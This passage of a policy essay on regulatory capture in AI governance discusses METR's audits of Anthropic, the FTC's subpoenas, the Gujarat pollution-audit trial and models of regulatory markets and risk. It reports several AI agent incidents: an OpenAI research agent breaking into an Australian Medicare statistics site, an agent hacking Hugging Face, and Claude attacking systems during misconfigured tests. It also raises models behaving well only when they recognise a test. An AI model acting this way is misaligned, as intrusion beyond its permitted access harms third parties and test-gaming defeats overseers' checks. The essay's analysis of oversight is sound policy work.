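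The same incidents show how a company's explanation can reach officials before anyone has checked it. Calvin, the lawyer who worked on SB 1047, complains that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. The tests were misconfigured, in that they told Claude it had no internet access when it did, but that doesn't explain why a model would attack what it found. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, notes that the company later walked the letter back and that Amodei conceded it could have handled this better.

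State laws also rely on companies to set many of their own standards. Calvin objects that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework that is weaker than its main safety policy and has no binding rules for models used only inside the company. Amodei defends the framework as necessary for flexibility. In Illinois, auditors will check companies against the companies' own plans, so a weak plan will also weaken the audit.

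Auditors may also be lenient with a developer that provides much of their income. Someone other than the developer could choose or pay them, but even an auditor who takes no money from the developer needs access to its models.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that has examined Anthropic most closely, shows how access can matter more than money. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned goals in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

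Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. This is only mildly reassuring, because models are improving quickly and the main reason for the low risk will disappear as they become more capable. They also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

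The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. After reading them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much and had no way of knowing it.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing. An earlier review also seems to have had some effect. In May, METR (2026) found that another section of an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version.

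Anthropic gave METR much better access in the autumn. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff can use almost the same internal systems as the company's own risk team, and that Anthropic can't veto their risk analysis. But it can still remove confidential information. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

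Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers speed up. This is plausible, because the assessment was about how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research, and spreading those methods could speed up a dangerous race. METR could also publish its main conclusions and a table showing which kinds of evidence it had to leave out. But outsiders still have to trust METR on much of the rest.

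METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as three. The assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is a tiny team for a company of Anthropic's size, but its conclusion was less reassuring than Anthropic's. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds.

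Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. He argues that METR isn't really independent, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

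METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, and its criticisms are too sharp for a captured reviewer. But Gyges is right about authority. If METR told Anthropic that a model was too dangerous to use, Anthropic could ignore the advice. METR could publish its conclusion, but a company that thought it was about to lose the race might accept the embarrassment.

### The Medicare breach

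A regulator can't respond to an incident that nobody reports to it. On 19 June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal AI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent couldn't access an Australian health agency's data, so it broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents released to parliament:

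| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Its security team confirms the weakness | 88 |

OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for security tips from the public, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to Sam Altman about both the delay and the choice of inbox. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, so the direct harm was probably small.

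The delay had two causes that need different remedies. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach because it was searching billions of agent runs after the fact, which calls for better monitoring. It then waited at least 29 days before telling anyone in the Australian government. A legal deadline could have prevented this second delay. A 72-hour limit starting on 12 August would have expired almost four weeks before OpenAI sent its email.

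Existing American laws wouldn't have helped much. New York's 72-hour deadline doesn't take effect until January 2027, and California's law probably didn't cover a breach that injured nobody. Neither state's law requires a company to warn a foreign government. Australia has set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone committed a crime, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

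OpenAI was also slow to notice its agent's attack on Hugging Face. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites sources who said OpenAI didn't notice the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it and someone had alerted the FBI. Rules that require companies to report incidents depend on the companies' ability to detect them.

### The Federal Trade Commission investigates

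The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can investigate companies without being invited to. It opened an investigation in the summer of 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October, as a spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*. Eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws on the day the FTC sent the subpoenas.

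On 26 October, the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify, the same day the company began pitching its shares to investors (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). An agency afraid of upsetting the industry would probably have chosen a less sensitive time. A self-regulation accord did not protect the companies from the investigation, which had become public in September, a day after technology leaders signed the accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

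FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also seems unlikely to take the companies' arguments on trust. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions.

This is good evidence that AI companies haven't captured every American regulator, but the FTC has so far only demanded evidence, with no reported penalty. Its powers also only partly cover the problem. It can punish a company that tells customers a product is safe when the company's own records show otherwise, but if an agent escapes from internal research and hacks a foreign government, the company may not have deceived any consumers.

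*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR. Checking whether an evaluator is independent could be very useful, but answering a long government demand takes time, and METR has few people to spare for it.

### Weak rules for the wrong firms

Even a well-enforced rule can make AI less safe if it applies to the wrong companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how, using a model with three players: a regulator that sets minimum safety levels, a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist that adapts the system for a particular use, such as medical screening.

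The regulator moves first and announces the minimums. The developer and the specialist then agree how to split the revenue. Next, the developer builds the system and brings it to a safety level β₀. The specialist moves last and raises safety to a final level β₁, or walks away, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version, which leaves out the system's performance, their profits are:

Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

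Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of final safety, δ is the developer's share of it, and c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each company. Because the costs are quadratic, each extra unit of safety costs more than the last.

Suppose they split the revenue equally, r is 4, and c₀ and c₁ are both 1. Each company then earns 2 for every unit of final safety and pays the square of the number of units it adds. With no rule, each adds 1 unit, because adding more would cost it more than the extra revenue. The final level is 2, and each makes a profit of 4 − 1 = 3.

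Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 1.6, below the product's current level of 2. The developer can then stop spending on safety altogether, because the specialist will have to reach 1.6 alone. This will cost the specialist 2.56, but it will still earn 3.2 and so will stay in business. The developer will also earn 3.2, at no cost, which is more than its old profit of 3. The rule has lowered safety from 2 to 1.6 and moved the whole cost onto the smaller company.

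| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.6 for the specialist only | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| 1.2 for the developer, 2.4 for the specialist | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

With these numbers, a minimum below 1.5 for the specialist changes nothing, because the developer would lose more revenue than it saved by quitting. A minimum just above 2 raises safety, and the developer has to contribute a little to keep the specialist in business. The rule backfires only between these levels, where it is strong enough for the developer to rely on but weaker than what the two companies would have done without it.

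The last row shows the model's more hopeful result. Each company pays for all the safety it adds but gets only half the extra revenue, so both invest too little without a rule. A rule that binds both lets each rely on the other to do more, and both make more profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that a rule can backfire in a wide range of cases, as long as the developer would have invested in safety without it and the specialist makes a profit.

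The model is simplified. It assumes that safer products earn more money, that a single number can measure safety, and that the regulator always catches violations. Real developers might also keep spending on safety out of conscience or fear of lawsuits. But the model still gives good reason to be suspicious when a large developer asks the government to regulate only the uses of AI, as IBM did in the Senate and Aleph Alpha did in Germany, because in the example such a rule raises the developer's profit and makes the public less safe. The EU's rules for general-purpose models and the three state laws avoid this particular problem because they put duties on the developers.

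### When the government bends oversight

Governments have their own interests and can use their power over AI companies to pursue them. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger national security.

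Two courts, applying different laws, have reached opposite conclusions about the government's actions. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. In September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

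The government's argument has some merit, because an army that depends on an AI model has good reason to worry if the supplier could change the model's behavior during a war. But the Pentagon could have taken the less drastic step of buying from someone else. If the California court is right, officials used a security power to punish a company for insisting on safety limits, and other developers will hesitate to insist on their own.

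The pressure here came from the government rather than industry, so this isn't regulatory capture, but it does complicate the case for giving regulators more power over AI companies. Ferguson, who leads the FTC's investigation, also co-chairs the president's AI task force. There is no evidence that the White House directed the subpoenas, and the incidents behind them were serious enough to justify an investigation. But an agency that can demand a company's records and question its executives could also use those powers against a company that had only refused the government something it wanted.

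## Safeguards against capture and the evidence for them

Researchers have proposed many safeguards against capture but tested few of them. The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial of pollution auditors in India. Support for the other safeguards comes mostly from case studies, interviews and theory.

A safeguard helps only against the channel of capture it blocks. A limit on job moves between regulators and the companies they regulate, for example, does not stop a company from hiding its test results.

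| Channel of influence | Safeguard | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors depend on the company they check | Someone else chooses and pays them | Higher fees, and auditors who know the company less well |
| Officials depend on companies for knowledge | Public experts with competitive pay | Public money |
| Companies can withdraw funding or computing power | Compulsory fees and public computing power | Public money or a new tax |
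| Companies lobby before the public sees a draft | Published meetings and drafts | Delay and less frank advice |
| Officials hope for a job in the industry | Cooling-off periods | Fewer expert recruits |
| Companies keep bad results secret | Protection for whistleblowers | Leaks and mistaken accusations |
| Nobody speaks for the public | A public advocate with a formal seat | Delay, and disputes over who represents the public |

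### The Gujarat audit trial

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must hire a private auditor, who measures their air and water pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The court that created this system in 1996 included safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

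Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement for two years. Their sample was 473 factories in two industrial regions. For about half of these, chosen at random, they changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit. Other factories reported paying about 24,000, which was often less than the measurements cost.
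3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a factory was within the legal limit. The new arrangement cut these false readings by 80%. The factories also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

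Nearly all of this reduction came from the dirtiest factories, probably because they had the most to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was just above the limit. The share of factories' readings that met the legal limit barely changed.

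Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly when the factory wasn't paying them. This suggests that the problem lay more in the arrangement than in the auditors' character, so hiring a more reputable auditor may not be enough.

The trial can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every factory in the new system got all of them. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor can take a higher fee without reporting more accurately, and if factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still attracts business. They estimate, very roughly, that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300.

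### How far the trial carries over to AI

| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | The factory, or the regulator for false reports |
| Gujarat, trial | The researchers, at random | A central pool | The regulator, but not the factory |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | Nobody, though METR gets free use of models | Anthropic, by withdrawing access |

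The conflict of interest applies well to AI audits. Duflo and colleagues believe that it exists in every market for outside auditors, and they knew of none in which the audited company didn't hire the auditor directly. But a central pool would solve only part of the problem for AI, because auditors would also need a legal right to see models and records.

Measurement is a bigger problem. Two engineers who sample the same wastewater should get similar numbers, but no comparable instrument can detect dangerous goals in a model. A second team could repeat a developer's tests, but if the tests are flawed, both teams will get the same wrong answer. A model might also behave well only because it recognises a test. Gujarat had a milder version of this problem, because factories knew when the auditor was coming and could run their cleaning equipment that day. For AI, the best equivalent of a surprise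 visit might be inspecting a random sample of what models did during ordinary work inside the company.

Random assignment is also harder with a handful of frontier developers than with hundreds of factories. Auditors need time to learn how a developer's systems work, so replacing them every year would waste much of their effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated audits. For example, a public body could assign an AI auditor for a nonrenewable three-year term.

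Finally, the Gujarat regulator could shut down factories. An honest audit of an AI developer may change little if the maximum penalty is a $1 million fine, or if the auditor can only check whether the company followed its own plan.

### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark have proposed regulatory markets, which would give private overseers a more ambitious role. The government would set safety targets and license private regulators, and every AI company would have to buy oversight from one of them. The regulators would compete for customers, which should push them to find cheaper and better ways of checking AI systems.

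A regulatory market can fail if the government rewards the wrong thing. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models two ways to pay private regulators. A "bounty" pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" incentive pays the regulator by default, but the government takes the money back if it misses one.

In the model, a regulator decides whether to invest in good detection. Companies see this decision and then choose whether to take safety precautions. Suppose good detection costs the regulator 1 and catches 60% of unsafe companies, a lax regulator catches none, and the government pays 1.2. The table shows the regulator's profit.

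| How companies behave | Bounty, careful regulator | Bounty, lax regulator | Vigilant, careful regulator | Vigilant, lax regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the regulator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The top row shows why bounties fail. A careful regulator frightens companies into behaving safely, so it has nobody to catch and earns no bounty. It does better by cutting its spending, and then the companies become unsafe again. The vigilant incentive rewards the regulator for deterring them. In general, this requires

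g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²)

where g is the government's payment, r_l and r_h are the profits of a lax and a careful regulator before that payment, and p_l is the lax regulator's chance of catching an unsafe company. Here the right-hand side is 1, so a payment of 1.2 is enough.

The other rows show the limits of the vigilant incentive. If companies have become safe out of habit, a lax regulator earns more than a careful one, so regulators may grow complacent and companies may start cutting corners again. If companies ignore regulators altogether, regulators don't profit from good detection under either system. A much larger payment would fix this, but it would also encourage strict oversight of products that pose little risk.

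The model also assumes that the government always discovers when a regulator has missed an unsafe company. To do this, the government would need much of the expertise that the private regulators were supposed to supply, and Bova and colleagues accept that it would have to keep monitoring the industry itself. Taking the money back is also little use if the miss has already led to a catastrophe.

### Choosing the most lenient overseer

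Before he advised the White House and joined OpenAI, Dean Ball proposed a voluntary system of private governance in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer that joined one would face a yearly audit. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its model couldn't sue the developer for ordinary carelessness. This protection wouldn't cover recklessness, gross negligence or deceit by the developer, or a model's escape during the developer's internal work.

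Ball prefers this to a single public agency partly because legislatures neglect even agencies whose work they support. The American bureau that enforces chip export controls has support from both parties but is short of money and uses outdated computer systems.

One objection to letting developers choose their overseer is that they will choose the most lenient one. American lenders could choose their regulator before the 2008 financial crisis. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which depended on fees from the institutions it supervised and had a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished the office after the crisis. Credit ratings show a similar pattern. Strobl and Xia, whom Duflo and colleagues cite, compared an agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency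 seemed to have more business at stake.

Ball's framework gives even careful developers a reason to avoid lax overseers. If a lax overseer lets one developer cause serious harm, the commission can revoke the overseer's licence, and every developer that overseer certified loses its legal protection.

This threat works only if developers think it is likely enough. Suppose a lenient overseer saves a developer $50 million a year, and losing legal protection would cost it $2 billion. If the yearly chance of revocation is 1%, the expected loss is $20 million a year, so the developer is better off with the lenient overseer. At 5%, the expected loss is $100 million, which exceeds the saving. The commission might also hesitate to revoke the licence of an overseer that most of the industry used, which would make the most popular overseer the safest choice.

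The Gujarat trial suggests that the scheme would work better if the commission assigned overseers to developers. The overseers could still compete, but for the commission's approval. Developers might be less willing to volunteer, though, so the scheme would probably have to be compulsory.

The legal protection would leave some victims of misuse without compensation from the developer. Ball suggests that legislators could limit the protection, for example to property damage below $500 million. To keep overseers independent, he also suggests making their staff sell shares in AI companies, keeping recent industry employees off their boards, and capping the proportion of staff who come from the industry.

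### Expertise and money

A government that uses private overseers still needs experts who can judge their work. Wei and colleagues say that government and civil society urgently need to build this expertise. In research summarised by Moss and Carpenter, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar found that three American health agencies with strong scientific staff kept more independence from industry than the agency that oversees gun dealers. This is only suggestive evidence that expertise helps agencies stay independent, because the health agencies also had more allies and public attention.

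Public bodies can recruit some AI experts, even though those experts could earn far more in industry. Even Ball, who doubts that a central regulator would work, accepts that the American and British AI safety institutes hired capable people despite government pay scales. Higher salaries would widen the choice of recruits but may do little on their own to prevent corruption. A study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, cited by Duflo and colleagues, found that higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely.

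More expertise won't always produce stricter rules. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that technical staff sometimes make Congress less likely to choose the most extreme regulation. This could be good if those rules were badly designed, but some of the technical staff have come from programmes that companies fund.

A compulsory fee would give a regulator money that no single company could withdraw. A fee of 0.1% on Anthropic's yearly revenue of $65 billion would raise $65 million, enough to employ 200 people at $325,000 each. But a fixed fee would be safer than one that grows with revenue, which gives the regulator a stake in the industry's growth. The agency overseeing the Deepwater Horizon had the same conflict of interest.

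A compulsory fee can still give companies influence over their regulator if the law behind it expires and has to be renewed. Drug companies' fees pay for much of the US Food and Drug Administration's work on new medicines, but Congress has to renew the fees every five years. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates with the industry over its targets for reviewing drugs, so companies regularly get a chance to bargain over how the agency works.

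For research, Wei and colleagues suggest public computing resources and independent funding for universities, think tanks and auditors. A government could favour researchers who agree with it, so several separate funders would be better than one.

### Meetings, job moves and whistleblowers

Outsiders can learn from a published list of meetings who is lobbying, but not what they asked for. One of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought such lists would help only slightly, and most doubted that transparency alone could curb industry influence. Publishing companies' edits to early drafts would probably help more, because the first draft strongly influences the final law. But officials might then get less candid advice, and some lobbying would move to phone calls and dinners.

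Cooling-off periods temporarily bar officials from joining or lobbying for the companies they oversaw. Research on whether such job moves bias officials' decisions gives mixed results. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to companies that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan et al., 2015) found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission tended to pursue cases more aggressively if they later joined law firms that defended such cases.

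A narrow restriction on former officials seems better than a long ban on working in AI. It could stop them from dealing with their old agency or with particular companies, while letting them use their technical skills elsewhere. A long ban would deter the people a testing agency needs, because their knowledge goes out of date quickly. Ethics offices could also be more useful if they understood the industry. One expert told Wei and colleagues that conflict-of-interest reviews are less rigorous for AI than for older fields, partly because reviewers don't know what the jobs involve.

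Keeping officials and companies apart has a drawback even when nobody changes jobs. Reiss (2012) argues that close relationships between regulators and companies can improve compliance and help regulators avoid rules with harmful side effects. In her view, whether a particular relationship serves the public is an empirical question.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports, such as alarming test results. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and the gap is large enough to suggest that these rewards matter, although healthcare differs in other ways too.

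For AI, whistleblower protection would need to cover contractors and warnings given before any harm occurs. A confidential channel to a regulator with technical staff would reduce the risk of leaking dangerous information and let the staff check an accusation before it damaged the company.

### A seat for the public

In *Tripartism* (1991), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argue that regulators and companies that deal with each other for years can learn to cooperate, but that their familiarity also makes capture easier. The usual remedies of rotating officials, limiting their discretion, or having one agency oversee several industries all make cooperation harder.

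Their solution, tripartism, gives a public interest group a formal role alongside the regulator and the company. The group can see the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations, and go to court if the regulator fails to enforce the law. Under an AI law of this kind, a group could read the results of a developer's safety tests and sue if the agency ignored a failure. The regulator could still cooperate with the company, but the group could observe their dealings.

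*Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence. A company could befriend an interest group's leaders or fund its allies. The group might also pursue its own aims at the public's expense, for example by blocking a useful compromise because outrage brings in donations.

American states have tried a related idea in hearings over electricity and telephone prices, where public advocates argue for consumers. This is easier than representing the public on AI, because almost every customer wants a lower bill. Daniel Schwarcz, whose research Moss and Carpenter summarise, found that consumer representatives work best when they share a clear purpose and have expertise and public legitimacy. Groups concerned with AI disagree about whether copyright, jobs, discrimination or extinction matters most. A public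 advocate who dealt only with catastrophic risks would have a clearer purpose, though other groups would reasonably ask for their own advocates.

The law professor James Kwak proposes a cheaper option, which is to appoint a devil's advocate inside the agency to argue against its assumptions, including those it picked up from industry. This might help with beliefs that regulators share with industry, which many of Wei and colleagues' experts thought no targeted rule could fix.

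Birhane and colleagues point out that safeguards are hard to introduce once capture is under way, and suggest public campaigns to put pressure on officials. Publicity has sometimes helped overcome a powerful industry's opposition. In 1980, after national reports about pollution at Love Canal in New York State, Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste, which chemical companies had fiercely opposed. However, waiting for a similar scandal over AI would be dangerous if the first one could be a catastrophe.

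### Rules that are hard to weaken

Size thresholds guard against entry-barrier capture by exempting small companies, but lobbyists can bargain over where any threshold is set. Ball points out that a threshold based on a model's characteristics quickly goes out of date. He would instead regulate the leading companies as a whole, including the models they use only internally. This would cover more of the danger, but the regulator would see more of a company's business and have more discretion, which it could abuse.

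A duty is harder to dilute if outsiders can easily tell whether a company has obeyed it. "Report every break-in within 72 hours" leaves less room for argument than "make reasonable efforts to report serious incidents". *The Dog and the Frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012) provides some evidence for simple rules from banking. Among about 100 large banks before the 2008 crisis, a simple ratio of capital to total assets predicted failure better than a complex ratio that weighted assets by risk, partly using the banks' own models. But a simple AI rule may miss a new danger or produce more reports of trivial incidents than officials can handle.

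Expiry dates can remove rules that protect established companies or no longer fit the technology. They also help companies that want weak rules, because opponents of a law only have to block its renewal instead of winning a majority to repeal it. The American ban on assault weapons ended this way in 2004. For safety duties, a compulsory review without automatic expiry is better. An expiry date makes more sense for an exemption or a freeze on state laws, because the protection returns if legislators do nothing.

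Overlapping regulators are harder to capture because a company has to win over more than one. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, quoted in Moss and Carpenter's book, argue that dividing information between regulators makes collusion more expensive. Nolan McCarty's work in the same book suggests, however, that splitting scarce expertise can leave every agency more dependent on industry.

Suppose one agency with all the available experts misses 30% of dangerous flaws. Two equally good agencies working independently would together miss only 9%. But if they have to split the experts between them and each misses 60%, together they will miss 36%, which is worse than having one agency. Companies would also have to answer many of the same questions twice. With so few AI specialists in government, a good compromise might be one strong testing body whose results several enforcers can use.

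### Less regulation as a safeguard

Some critics think the best safeguard is to regulate less. If a government can't license AI companies, they can't capture the licensing process. Most of the safeguards described here also cost money, take time and create another office that somebody could influence. Moss and Carpenter, however, would scrap a rule only in cases of strong capture, which they suspect are rare.

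The usual reply to proposals to prevent capture by removing rules is that corrosive capture thrives without them. A developer that wants no independent audits gets what it wants if the legislature abolishes them to prevent capture. The absence of enforcement can also become hard to reverse. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said technology companies had broken old rules for as long as ten years, in some cases because officials didn't understand what was happening. The expert's main example was Facebook's racially targeted housing advertisements. Each year without enforcement made the lack of protection seem more normal, and companies built their systems around it.

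People who want fewer rules often rely on the courts instead. Ball objects that judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would then set the first safety standards. He adds that victims receive only about half of the compensation in American injury cases, and the rest goes to lawyers and other costs. Courts can still deter carelessness, but they mostly act after someone has been harmed.

The case for less regulation is strongest against licences and slow approvals, which can keep competitors out. It is much weaker against incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent audits of the largest developers, because these rules give a company little power over its rivals and are the ones a company with something to hide would most like to remove.

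## How to compare institutional and technical sources of risk

Money and expertise used to prevent capture can't also be used to make AI systems safer. Someone who wants to reduce existential risk might therefore estimate how much of it comes from capture and how much from misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals nobody intended), and work on whichever is larger.

Institutional and technical sources of risk overlap because regulatory capture is mostly a risk factor. If a captured rule lets through a model that then escapes human control, the catastrophe has both an institutional and a technical cause, and fixing either might have prevented it. Counting the catastrophe under both headings overstates the total risk, while counting it under only one understates the other.

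### A simple model

A small model makes the overlap easier to see. Its numbers are purely illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them.

P = a[1 − (1 − c)r − cs]

- P is the chance of a catastrophe.
- a is the chance that a technical failure arises that would be catastrophic if no rule stopped it.
- c is the chance that industry has captured the rules.
- r is the chance that uncaptured rules stop the failure.
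- s is the chance that captured rules stop it.

The part in square brackets is the chance that the rules don't stop the failure. If a is 0.10, c is 0.5, r is 0.6 and s is 0.1, the rules stop 35% of failures and miss 65%. The chance of a catastrophe is then 0.10 × 0.65, or 6.5%.

| Change | Chance of catastrophe | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | None |
| Remove capture | 4% | 2.5 points |
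| Halve a | 3.25% | 3.25 points |
| Do both | 2% | 4.5 points |

The two separate reductions add up to 5.75 points, but making both changes lowers the risk by only 4.5. The other 1.25 points are catastrophes that either change alone would have prevented. Once researchers have halved a, good rules have half as many failures left to catch, so removing capture reduces the risk by half as much.

Percentages of the total risk can't be divided between the two sources either, because removing capture would eliminate 38% of the risk and removing technical failures would eliminate all of it, which adds up to 138%. The table also slightly understates the relative value of technical work, because it compares removing capture completely with only halving a. Halving c would reduce the risk by just 1.25 points.

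### Dividing the joint gain

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a group achieves among its members when each member's contribution depends on who else has already joined. His method can be applied here by imagining the changes made one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each one adds when it is made.

| Order | Removing capture adds | Halving a adds |
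|---|---|---|
| Capture first | 2.5 points | 2 points |
| Halving a first | 1.25 points | 3.25 points |
| Average | 1.875 points | 2.625 points |

The averages, called Shapley values, add up to exactly 4.5. With two changes, the method simply splits the 1.25-point overlap equally.

Shapley values divide credit sensibly but are a poor guide to what to do next. A donor who can fund only one change should compare 2.5 with 3.25. A donor who is sure that other people will halve *a* should value removing capture at 1.25. Both donors also need to know what each change costs.

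### How much good rules would help

In this model, removing capture lowers the risk by a × c × (r − s), where r − s is the gap between what good rules and captured rules can stop. Suppose nobody knows how to detect dangerous goals in an AI system, so even an honest, well-funded regulator approves most dangerous systems. If r is only 0.15, the chance of a catastrophe is 8.75%, and removing capture lowers it to 8.5%. The gain shrinks from 2.5 percentage points to 0.25 because good rules would stop little more than captured ones.

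The value of a doesn't affect the ranking, because it multiplies both gains equally. Two people who put the chance of a catastrophic failure at 1% and 50% should rank the two changes in the same order if they agree about the rules. With c at 0.5 and s at 0.1, removing capture beats halving a only if r is above 0.7. People who disagree about whether capture deserves priority may therefore disagree mostly about how well regulation could ever work.

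Technical research can also make capture matter more. Suppose researchers invent better safety tests that raise r from 0.15 to 0.6, but captured regulators won't use them. The tests lower the risk by 4.5 points if there is no capture, but by only 2.25 points if c is 0.5. Research that makes failures easier to catch therefore needs good regulation to be worth much, whereas research that makes failures rarer partly replaces it.

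### What the model leaves out

In the model, a is fixed, but capture could raise it by speeding up a race between developers. If companies get safety duties removed, each may cut its own testing for fear that its competitors will. Suppose a is 0.12 when the rules are captured and 0.10 when they aren't. The total risk is then 7.4%, and removing capture would lower it by 3.4 percentage points. Entry-barrier capture could have the opposite effect by leaving fewer companies to race. But with these numbers, captured rules would be safer than good ones only if a fell below about 0.044 under capture.

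Captured rules might also increase risk, as in the model where weak safety rules let developers spend less on safety, and s would then be negative. If s is −0.1, captured rules add one failure for every ten that would have happened without them, and removing capture gains 3.5 points.

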